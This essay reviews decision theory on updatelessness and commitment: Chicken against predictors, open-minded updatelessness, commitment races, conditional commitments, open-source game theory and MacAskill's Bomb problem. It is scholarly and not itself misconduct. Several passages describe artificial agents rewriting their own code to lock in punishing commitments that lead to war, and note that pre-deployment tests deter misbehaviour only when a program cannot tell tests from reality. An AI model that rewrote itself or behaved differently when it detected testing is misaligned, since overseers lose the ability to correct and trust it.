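The agent also can't survey the list of statements, because it has never thought of some of them and others are so simple that considering them would reveal whether they are true. It may have to adopt a sorting rule without knowing everything the rule will exclude. It could study the rule first, but that takes computation too, and the agent may learn something it would have done better to ignore. At each point, Soto's agent can think a bit more about a rule or commit to it.

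An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use, because, as Soto points out, that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the agent has computed the digit and found that it is even, it will see no reason to ignore that fact.

### Computing freely and patching the rest

One of Soto's readers proposed a simpler rule, that the agent should update on everything it computes and remain updateless about what it observes. Such an agent pays Omega when the mugging depends on a coin, but not when it depends on a digit the agent has already computed. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and the reader expected it to cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. The reader doubted that muggings over digits would come up often. Where they did, the agent could use a commitment device, such as another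 agent built to deal with Omega.

Under this compromise, the updateless theory covers observations, and commitment devices cover any computations that would make the agent lose a good bargain. An agent that adopts the compromise and hasn't yet computed Nesov's digit should value a device at $4,950, the same amount as a follower of CDT or EDT would.

Soto objected that the line between computing and observing isn't sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* illustrates this with an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the answer to the problem. Another participant in Soto's discussion defended the distinction, arguing that unlimited computing power would answer every computational question but leave many possible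 worlds open. That difference is real in principle, but in practice an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's screen has observed the result of a computation, so the rule must be clear about whether this counts as computing or observing.

Soto was more worried that other agents might not adopt the same restraint and commit before thinking, as players of Chicken can. The reader admitted that the compromise would lose some value and didn't present it as a full solution. The reader compared it to the devices that a follower of EDT would want in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems.

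But a follower of EDT can think about transparent boxes for as long as she likes before buying a device, provided she doesn't look inside. An agent that needs a device to protect it from facts it could compute can't prepare as freely, because working out which commitments are wise may also reveal the facts it needs to avoid learning. Soto replied that the agent therefore has to choose its patch before it has thought much about anything, and may choose a bad one.

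## Chicken against a predictor: commitments made in ignorance

An agent that must bind itself before it has thought much is in an even worse position when others are doing the same. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can either dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, and if both dare, they crash. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) adds a predictor to this game. The predictor moves first, and a driver called Alice sees its move before making her own. It foresees perfectly how she would respond to each move, and it dares only if she would then swerve.

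Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. If both swerve, she gets something between 0 and −1. She has four policies:

| If the predictor swerves | If the predictor dares | The predictor's move | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | dare | swerves | 0 |
| swerve | dare | swerves | between 0 and −1 |
| dare | swerve | dares | −1 |
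| swerve | swerve | dares | −1 |

An updateful Alice swerves once the predictor has dared, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this, so it dares. If she can use a device to bind herself to daring before the predictor forecasts her move, it swerves and she gains 1. An updateless Alice gets the same result without a device. Her policy works like a refusal to pay a blackmailer, and against a perfect predictor she never has to dare against a dare and take the −10.

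The predictor has to be very accurate, though. Suppose it is right with probability *a*, whether or not Alice is bound. She then expects −10 × (1 − *a*) if she is bound and −*a* if she isn't, so binding is worthwhile only if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Alice needs a more accurate predictor than the hitchhiker did because she risks a crash to avoid a small loss, while he risked a small fare to save his life. His deposit was worthwhile with a driver who was right just over half the time.

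### A predictor that never backs down

Macé and colleagues next suppose that some predictors are "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever Alice's policy is. Such a predictor might enjoy crashing, or might have wrongly forecast that she would swerve. Alice can't tell in advance which type she faces. If the probability of the crazy type is *p*, her two serious options are worth:

Always dare: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

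Dare only if the predictor swerves: −1

The second option is worth −1 because both types dare against it. Always daring is therefore best only if *p* is below 1/10.

Alice's commitment is a gamble because the predictor might be crazy. If *p* is 1 in 20, always daring is worth −0.5, so she should commit to it. But if the predictor then dares, she can infer that it is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved, and her commitment still makes her crash. She loses 9 more than she would by swerving, because she committed to a policy that helps only against a normal predictor, which she now knows she isn't facing. Someone who pays Omega after the coin lands tails is in the same position.

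### Thinking of the crazy type too late

Now suppose that Alice commits before crazy predictors have ever crossed her mind. This is different from thinking them unlikely. If she gave them a probability of one percent, she could include them in her calculation, but her beliefs don't contain them at all. She is sure that the predictor will swerve if she always dares, so she commits to daring. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that it might be crazy. Macé and colleagues call this awareness growth. (They note that she might suspect her own eyes instead, but they set that aside.)

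If Alice is *closed-mindedly* updateless, she ignores the new idea and keeps to her plan. If she is *open-mindedly* updateless, she asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the outset, had she thought of it, and revises her prior to match. Of the policies consistent with what she has already done, she then follows the one that is best under the revised prior.

Suppose she decides that she should have treated the two types as equally likely, so *p* is 1/2.

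| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | *Ex ante* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitment | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve on thinking of the crazy type | −1 | −1 | −1 |

By her revised prior, she does better by 4 if she swerves.

This doesn't make her updateful, because an updateful Alice swerves whenever she sees the predictor dare. The open-minded Alice gets from seeing this only the idea that crazy predictors exist, and otherwise ignores it. If she decided that she should have given them a probability of 1 in 20, she would still dare and crash.

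Much therefore depends on *p*, and Macé and colleagues don't say how to set it. They call equal odds unrealistic and suggest that Alice might consider how evolution would have shaped her possible rivals. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, requires an agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of possibilities it already knew about. This doesn't help Alice, who knew about only one type and needs a probability for the other. The philosopher Pettigrew thinks that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change when awareness grows. Alice therefore has to guess, whereas Nesov's agent could easily work out what she would have believed about a fair coin before the toss.

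Most commitment devices are closed-minded. A driver who has thrown out her steering wheel can't act on a new idea. The unaware Alice would give up as much as 1 for such a device, but if *p* should have been 1/2, the device leaves her worse off by 4. She can't write in an exception for crazy predictors, because she hasn't thought of them. An updateless theory has an advantage here, since it can at least prescribe rerunning the calculation with the missing possibility included. Closed-mindedness can also leave her with no instructions, for instance if she discovers a rule that forbids the act she had planned. Macé and colleagues suggest that she could then follow the closest policy still possible.

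Alice might suspect from the start that she has overlooked something. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, models an agent who knows she is unaware of some of her options. Such an agent is unwilling to commit to future choices, even to a plan that makes them depend on uncertain events. Steele and Stefánsson argue that principles of rational choice can still guide someone who expects her awareness to grow. But if Alice stays uncommitted in Chicken, a normal predictor dares and she loses 1.

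### Exploiting an open mind

The open-minded Alice does worse than the closed-minded one against a normal predictor. The predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it dares, though it would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by expanding the agent's awareness and the agent, judged from its new point of view, does worse against that adversary as a result.

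Macé and colleagues also define a cautious version of open-mindedness, in which an agent revises her policy unless doing so would make her exploitable. In this game, the cautious Alice always dares, which she values at −5 once she has thought of the crazy type. The exploitable Alice gets −1. They conclude that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and *ex ante* optimal. They prefer *ex ante* optimality and think the cautious version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

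Their preference seems right, because keeping an open mind leaves Alice no worse off than if she had been well informed from the beginning. If she had known about both types then and thought them equally likely, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would still have dared against her.

Macé and colleagues compare only policies that settle each act outright, and Alice can do slightly better by leaving one of them to chance. Suppose that the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and that it can foresee her probabilities but not how her randomising will turn out. If she responds to a dare by daring with a probability just above 1/10, a normal predictor expects slightly less than −1 from daring, so it swerves. Against a crazy predictor she expects about

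0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

With *p* at 0.5, this policy is worth about −0.95, which is a little better than swerving, and a normal predictor can no longer exploit Alice. The conflict returns when *p* is above about 0.53, because always swerving against a dare is then the better policy. Alice also needs a device or an updateless rule to follow the mixed policy, since she will certainly swerve if she chooses afresh after seeing the predictor dare.

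### Racing to commit

So far only Alice has had the chance to commit. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when everyone can. The agents choose acts entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. They give in to commitments others have already made, and profit by making commitments others will give in to. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins.

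Alice's commitment counts as first because the predictor's move depended on her policy, even though the predictor moved earlier. An agent can learn about a rival's commitments by thinking as well as by watching. If Alice works out that her rival is bound to dare, she will swerve. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about the other, when it knows least.

Suppose each of two drivers can either commit now to daring or wait. If only one commits, the other sees the commitment and swerves. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver commits now.

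Commit now: −10*q*

Wait: −*q* − 0.5 × (1 − *q*)

Committing is better if *q* is below 1 in 19. If each driver puts it at 3 percent, each expects −0.3 from committing and about −0.52 from waiting, so both commit and crash. Each did the arithmetic correctly but erred by not considering that the other was doing the same calculation. However, a driver who stops to consider this risks still thinking when the other commits.

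Such a crash may come long after the commitments. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule for dividing gains. Many years later they meet and go to war.

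Kokotajlo argues that even if such capable agents saw this coming, they would weigh the benefits of further thought against the benefits of being early, and would still commit much sooner than is good for them collectively. Threats and costly fights are rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that an artificial agent could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. Kokotajlo isn't certain that races will be a big problem, but on first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later "glad that I couldn't actually commit to anything then".

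Open-mindedness makes hasty commitments less dangerous, because an agent can revise them, but it may not end the race. Kokotajlo objects that agents could still compete to influence one another's revised priors. A rival could adopt an outlandish strategy so that when Alice thinks of it, she decides she should have expected it and gives in. A defender can answer that Alice is only learning about something she would have wanted to take into account. Even if that is a good reason for her to give in, her willingness to do so gives rivals a reason to adopt such strategies early.

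### Soto and Yudkowsky on what to ignore

If Alice lets her action depend on her rival's, she can avoid a crash, but her rival can then control what she does. If she ignores her rival's action, she keeps her bargaining power but risks a crash. Soto claims that no rule can settle when an agent should respond to a piece of information without taking the agent's beliefs into account. Someone who expects most rivals to back down will ignore what they do, while someone who expects most of them to be crazy will respond to it. Two updateless agents with different priors can therefore adopt policies that lead to a crash, even though each agent's policy is best according to its own prior.

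Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. On his view, learning just means responding to new information as one's earlier self would have wanted, and that earlier self could always have wanted to ignore it. Information could harm such an agent only if someone punished it for knowing something, even though the punisher lost by doing so.

Soto agreed with this description, and said that describing agents as "scared" to learn was a simplification for lay readers. But the earlier self can still choose the wrong information to ignore. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent needn't keep itself ignorant, but not that agents with different priors will choose compatible policies. Soto knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would converge on compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness. As such agents get better at coordinating, they also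 get better at finding ways to take a little more for themselves.

Yudkowsky had given Kokotajlo a more specific answer. Two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and one of them has committed to accepting no less than $6. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would agree to this with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then average slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so she gains nothing by the demand, however early she committed. If someone makes the demand anyway, Yudkowsky would average about $3.33, compared with $4 if he always gave in. He would accept this loss to discourage such demands.

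This is the same method as Alice's randomised policy, and it copes fairly well with honest disagreement. Suppose the other person thinks her fair share is $4, while she sincerely thinks it is $6. He would agree to her demand with a probability just below 4/6, so they would still reach a deal about two times in three. Kokotajlo's two agents fight whenever their standards differ. But this method solves one simple game. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn it into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that a basic structural problem remained unsolved.

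### Commitments that respond to each other

The drivers in a commitment race bind themselves to one act, whatever the other does. A conditional commitment makes the act depend on the other side's commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment is enough to secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one isn't. If one player binds herself to cooperate whatever the other does, the other does better by defecting.

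Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a divorcing couple. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and each can hire a lawyer to make that choice. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Suppose that each spouse gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The wife's results are these:

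| Wife's choice | Husband: flexible lawyer | Husband: tough lawyer | Husband: no lawyer, cooperates | Husband: no lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No lawyer, aggressive | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is never worse for either spouse than any other choice. If both hire one, they cooperate and neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, since neither spouse gains by switching alone.

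Conditional commitments need careful wording. If both spouses commit to doing whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual aggression both fit their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions fits. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other side's *device* rather than to the act it produces. Every pair of devices must also lead to a definite result.

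Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many options, there is a single set of devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, every pair of individually rational payoffs that a joint plan could produce. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least as much as she could get when the other player was trying to minimize her payoff. The joint plan may use chance, and the players may choose their devices at random. The devices are voluntary. A player can decline to commit and play the original game, and the other player's device then can't respond to the act she chooses.

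In the proof, each player submits a proposed joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome with the probabilities in the plan. If one player picks her number at random, every result is equally likely, so the other can't influence the draw. If the plans differ, both devices play the fallback acts, which the players have chosen to keep each other's payoffs low. Neither player can gain by proposing a different plan.

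The theorem assumes that the players know the game and the available devices, and that each device can respond to the device the other side has chosen. Kalai and colleagues say that their method extends to more players if those who punish a defector can coordinate. Others have relaxed the assumption that everyone has the same information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) proves a version for players with private information, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) studies devices that can reveal such information conditionally.

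In Chicken, each driver can be sure of at least −1 by swerving. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which Alice gets 0 and her rival −1, another with these results reversed, and a fair lottery that gives each −0.5 on average. All of these avoid a crash, but each driver wants a different one. Kalai and colleagues compare the difficulty of settling on one to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expect ordinary conversation to solve this in most cases. Conversation is less likely to help if each side tries to commit to its favourite contract before they talk.

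Punishment also works less well in Chicken than in the divorce. A flexible lawyer who meets a tough one responds aggressively, which is the best reply anyway. A driver who wants to punish a rival for always daring has to crash, which gives a payoff 9 lower than swerving. Conditional commitments therefore secure cooperation fairly easily in the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't remove the advantage of committing first in Chicken.

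### What each side can see

Conditional commitments also need more visibility than simple ones. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study how much has to be visible. They start from programs that read each other's code. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the limit is large enough, two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, DupocBot defects and the other program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved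 this last result, which had been an open problem, and checked the proof by computer.

Duclaux and colleagues then suppose that each program gets only partial information about the other. They prove that if both players can always replace their programs with ones that act differently but look the same to their opponents, the outcomes of equilibria without randomising are exactly those of the original game, so in a prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They add that testing a program beforehand deters bad behaviour only if the program can't tell the tests from the real interaction. The hitchhiker's deposit likewise depended on what the driver could detect.

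Agents can read commitments in ordinary language as well as in code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026), each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player has a sum of money and can share it equally or keep it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what that player does. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping came last. The ranking depends on the mix of strategies, seven of which were conditional. When the winning strategy met itself, sharing and keeping were both consistent with the documents, and the model chose sharing. Language models can also write the commitments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner 2025), models played by submitting programs, and they wrote code that analysed their opponents'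 code and adapted to it.

Better commitments can aid extortion as well as cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for commitments that leave no player worse off than under their default way of playing. In one of their settings, the players agree how the outcome of a substitute game will determine their acts in the real one, and then play the substitute game. For some cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient methods for deciding whether such improvements exist, and for others they showed that the question is computationally hard.

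If Alice could read the predictor's program, she could commit to swerving for crazy predictors and daring against normal ones. She would get −1 from the first type and 0 from the second. With *p* at 1/2, her expected payoff would be −0.5, better than under any of her earlier policies. But she would need to have thought of crazy predictors before writing the commitment. Her policy would also reward predictors for being crazy, so a normal one that could rewrite itself before she committed would have a reason to become crazy. To discourage this, she would have to dare against any predictor that had made itself crazy to influence her, and crash if it followed through.

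## Bomb: one general commitment in place of many

Alice's commitment covers only one game of Chicken and the predictors she has thought of. To do well in all the problems so far, an agent would need a deposit for the desert, a contract for Omega, a patch against blackmail and many other commitments, each in place before its own deadline. A single general commitment would avoid the inelegance that Yudkowsky and Soares object to, and would also cover problems that nobody has listed. But people could word such a commitment in several ways, and some versions look more like new decision theories than commitments.

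### Rewriting oneself once

One candidate is Son of X, the agent that a follower of theory X would turn itself into. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the case where X is causal decision theory (CDT). If a CDT agent can program a new agent that it expects to face Newcomb's problem, it will write a Son of CDT rather than another CDT agent.

Stastny points out that this requires no new principle of rationality. Committing is an act, and X already recommends the acts that are best by its own standard. So if committing to the best policy is the best available act, X recommends doing it at the earliest opportunity.

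The agent's beliefs at the time it rewrote itself become its prior. These include its guesses about arithmetic it hadn't yet done, which is why Garrabrant could equate Son of X with updatelessness about computation. Stastny finds Son of X relatively unproblematic, but concludes that it can't justify ignoring facts the agent started out knowing. Son of CDT also keeps the time limit on causal commitments.

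Schmied's essay on "commitment theory" describes a version of the idea that a human reader could act on immediately. Everyone agrees that someone who can bind herself beforehand to refuse a blackmailer should do so. Schmied goes further and proposes committing now to do, in every later situation, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this "the great commitment" and invites readers to make it on the count of three. He thinks the details can wait because the commitment is good by definition.

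Some readers were less sure. One felt part of their mind trying to make the commitment while another part screamed that doing so without thinking it through would be stupid. Another jokingly asked whether they had just committed to demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide the money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The concern is serious, though, because two people who both commit to getting $9 will leave with nothing.

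The great commitment also isn't quite good by definition. If "good" means good according to CDT on the day the agent commits, the commitment is the same as Son of CDT. If the commitment covers everything the agent would have wanted to commit to at any earlier time, it also applies to predictions somebody has already made, and a causal agent would decline that part. Schmied thinks this hardly matters to humans, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail.

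Humans may also be unable to make such a commitment. Schmied thinks they can, and compares it to telling yourself to get up early tomorrow, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it. But the person who "precommitted" to doing the dishes had done much the same, and he still had to decide the next day. The great commitment is a commitment device only if it leaves nothing to decide. Schmied describes it as a deep psychological change, after which a person feels that "acting correctly" means being loyal to her past self. He grants that it is an empirical question whether people could keep the commitment with their lives at stake.

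### A rule that needs no past act

In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never made a commitment. She needs no willpower, plans or foresight, and Meacham contrasts his rule in this respect with the planning theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen.

The rule ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy *S* assigns an available act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's beliefs, her utilities and her options at the time. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy is

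CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where the sum runs over every way *w* the world might be, ic stands for the agent's initial beliefs and iu for her initial utilities. The agent performs whatever act the highest-ranking strategy assigns to her present situation. As before, the colon can have a causal or an evidential reading.

Taken literally, this formula would have an adult who once wanted only sweets arrange her life around sweets. It also requires her to know what her initial beliefs were. Meacham offers a second version that uses only her current state of mind:

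CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σ icᵢ(w : S) · u(w)

Here u stands for her current utilities, each icᵢ is a set of beliefs she might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is how likely she now thinks it is that she started with icᵢ. In an invented example, she meets Omega but can't remember what she used to think of the coin. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she believed it was fair and a 90 percent chance that she believed it would land heads one time in a thousand. The expected value of paying is $4,950 by the first set of beliefs and −$89.90 by the second. The weighted average is about $414, so she pays.

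Meacham reports that several people asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current beliefs, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right, and that if it means following the cohesive rule, she is already being reasonable. He thinks we are justified in accepting the rule to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. A case where its advice seems terrible is therefore a fair test of the rule.

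### Judging character as well as acts

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) keeps CDT and applies it more widely. Moral philosophers distinguish a standard for judging something from a method for meeting that standard. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, but someone who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than someone who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, CDT can be the standard for judging acts without being the best method for choosing them.

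According to MacAskill's Global CDT, the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same standard applies to dispositions, rules and characters. So defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right character is a cooperative one, for instance because others can tell what a person's character is. MacAskill thinks blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker are similar. He prefers to describe such cases as irrational acts that result from rational dispositions, rather than as "rational irrationality", as some people do.

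This proposal is modest because a causal agent could already value a disposition for its effects. It also keeps the time limit. Schmied adds that Global CDT gives no reason to pay Omega when the agent never anticipated the game and so formed no disposition for it. For Schmied, ordinary dispositions and rules are imperfect approximations of an updateless rule, which determines the right commitment separately for every situation.

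### Priors, counterfactuals and vantage points

The general versions save the agent from listing problems, but each still leaves important choices open. An updateless rule needs a prior, and the agent's situation doesn't supply one. In *coherent care*, an essay that defends much of updateless decision theory, Demski calls this "a real cost". An agent using CDT or EDT needs only her present beliefs and, for CDT, causal information. An updateless agent must also know how likely she was to end up where she is. Son of X has an obvious prior, the beliefs it held when it rewrote itself, but those beliefs may have been foolish.

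The agent also needs a way to decide what would have been different if she had committed to something else. Schmied treats this as a separate question that already divides CDT from EDT. On FDT, everything running the same algorithm would have changed too. MacAskill doubts there is always a fact about which things run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign means the opposite abroad, but different things if it means what it means to us. Valuing a commitment only for its causal effects avoids this difficulty.

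A case from Schwarz shows how much these choices matter. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and Schwarz counts this against FDT.

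The general commitments give different results in this case. Under Son of CDT, the man has no children, because none of his commitments can affect what his father did. Under Son of EDT, he also has none, because he already knew he existed by the time he could commit to anything, so his choice tells him nothing about his father. The causal version of cohesive decision theory gives the same result. But if he uses the evidential version and starts from the beliefs he would hold with no evidence at all, he doesn't yet know that he exists. A strategy of having children is then good evidence that his father had them too, so he has children and is miserable.

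### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a problem called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a live bomb, and the agent will burn slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor made her prediction by simulating the agent, and erred only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and will never face another predictor.

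Schmied's version makes it explicit that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*. If there is no bomb, she can take Left for nothing. Write *D* for the amount in dollars at which she values avoiding this death. Her two serious policies are:

| On seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | *Ex ante* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| take Left | no bomb, $0 | bomb, −*D* | −*D* × 10⁻²⁴ |
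| take Right | bomb, −$100 | no bomb, $0 | −$100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴) |

Committing to Left is better unless *D* is more than about $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she values her life at $10 billion, the risk of burning costs her a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar, and she should pay almost $100 for a device that commits her to Left. Anyone who would cross a road to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of dying for the same money, which counts against the objection that no sum would make up for such a death.

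The conclusion depends on the agent's complete trust in the story. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the note's author was a murderer who plants a bomb regardless of her prediction. Committing to Left would then be worthwhile only if the agent valued her life at less than about $100,000, so most updateless agents would take Right too. Schmied says that anyone who saw the bomb in real life should rethink all her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad. We can use Bomb to test a theory only if we set such doubts aside.

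### In front of the bomb

Now suppose she sees the bomb. Son of X takes Left if it rewrote itself in time. Son of CDT must have done so before the predictor ran her simulation, while Son of EDT need only have done so before learning about the bomb. Someone who had made the great commitment would also take Left. Schmied imagines such a person weeping, lunging for the other box and finding that she can't touch it. An agent who follows cohesive decision theory takes Left even if she has never committed to anything.

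| | If she committed in time | If she never committed |
|---|---|---|
| Son of CDT or Son of EDT | she takes Left | she should take Right |
| Great commitment | she takes Left, though it is irrational | she should take Right |
| Cohesive decision theory | she should take Left | she should take Left |
| Global CDT | she should take Right, though it was right to become someone who takes Left | she should take Right |

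MacAskill thinks that advising the agent to take Left is far worse than any advice CDT or EDT gives. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the best one. The agent in Bomb knows that she will burn if she takes Left and pay $100 if she takes Right, so under this principle she should take Right. Leaving $1,000 in a transparent box also violates the principle, but the loss is much smaller.

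Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and no future blackmailer will learn of the payment. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane" because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

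In comments under MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. MacAskill's story includes one because it gives the predictor's error rate, which puts the odds at a trillion trillion to one in favour of an agent who would take Left. Demski compared objecting that she might see the bomb anyway to objecting to a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Demski would accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs that applies only when the agent is certain from the start, but the agent in Bomb becomes certain only when she sees the bomb.

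MacAskill also argued that judging choices by the prior is absurd in ordinary life. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski rightly replied that this confuses policies with acts. The best policy by her earlier beliefs was to try both and eat whichever she liked more.

The comparison with gambling is less convincing. A gambler who loses has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent in Bomb has to bring about her own loss and can still avoid it by paying $100. The comparison fits an agent who has bound herself and is no longer choosing, but the dispute is about whether an unbound agent should act as if she were bound. Gauthier's revised view would let the unbound agent take Right, since keeping to her policy would leave her far worse off than if she had never had it.

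Wei Dai thought one version of Bomb does succeed as an objection, at least for humans. Whether it succeeds depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake. Taking Right then can't have influenced the prediction, so even an updateless agent takes Right.

If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she is selfish and cares only about *this* person, whoever that turns out to be. She takes Right, because if she is simulated she will vanish whatever she chooses, and if she is real Left will kill her. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to a particular person's place in them. A commenter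 replied that even this selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, and that her only failure was not doing so. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that "no binding commitment was in fact made" and that taking Right was now rational. Dai wasn't sure how to reply to her, except by showing that such selfishness is mistaken.

This concession matters because the theory's originator made it and because many people are selfish in roughly this way. For them, making a commitment in time leads to different results from following a rule about hypothetical commitments, and they have reason to accept only the actual commitment.

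If the agent instead wants the real person to do well, even if she herself is simulated, CDT accepts whichever policy she expects to follow, much as it accepted several policies for Dorothea and her twin. If she expects to take Left, the real agent will see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases, so the bomb in front of her is almost certainly simulated, and Left is the better choice even under CDT. If she expects to take Right, the real agent will nearly always see a bomb, so she may well be real, and Left is too dangerous.

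One of Schmied's readers said this was the only argument for taking Left they could understand. Schmied replied that it doesn't settle what the agent should do if she really is in the situation. The argument also doesn't apply to Schmied's own version of the problem, which leaves out the simulation.

### Whether keeping the commitment is irrational

Schmied accepts that taking Left is irrational by the ordinary standard. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which studies which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. This lets a follower of CDT agree with supporters of FDT about what to do without accepting that she can affect the past or that burning to death is rational.

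Dai objected to this compromise in the comments under Schmied's essay. Dai argued that what is rational is part of the question of what one *should* do, and didn't want to concede that we should make ourselves irrational before ruling out the simpler view that we should always do what is rational. Dai cared more about getting the concept of rationality right than about making particular recommendations easier to accept, and worried that the compromise would lead more people to adopt the ideas in the short run but cause lasting confusion.

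Schmied answered that the essay was mainly meant to start a conversation, and that FDT's supporters are probably closer to the truth. People who accepted the great commitment could stop arguing about Newcomb's problem and start on the deeper disagreements. Schmied also suggested that rationality may have two parts, choosing well and keeping commitments. When asked whether this had worked in practice, Schmied said there had been no chance to try it.

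The compromise works well for someone who has bound herself. On Schwarz's account, she no longer decides anything in front of the bomb, so there is no irrational decision to explain. It works less well if the great commitment is only a strong sense of loyalty to her past self. She then chooses Left because she thinks it is right, and Schmied wanted to avoid the question of whether it is. If she would rather die than betray her earlier self, CDT also recommends Left, but only because her preferences have changed.

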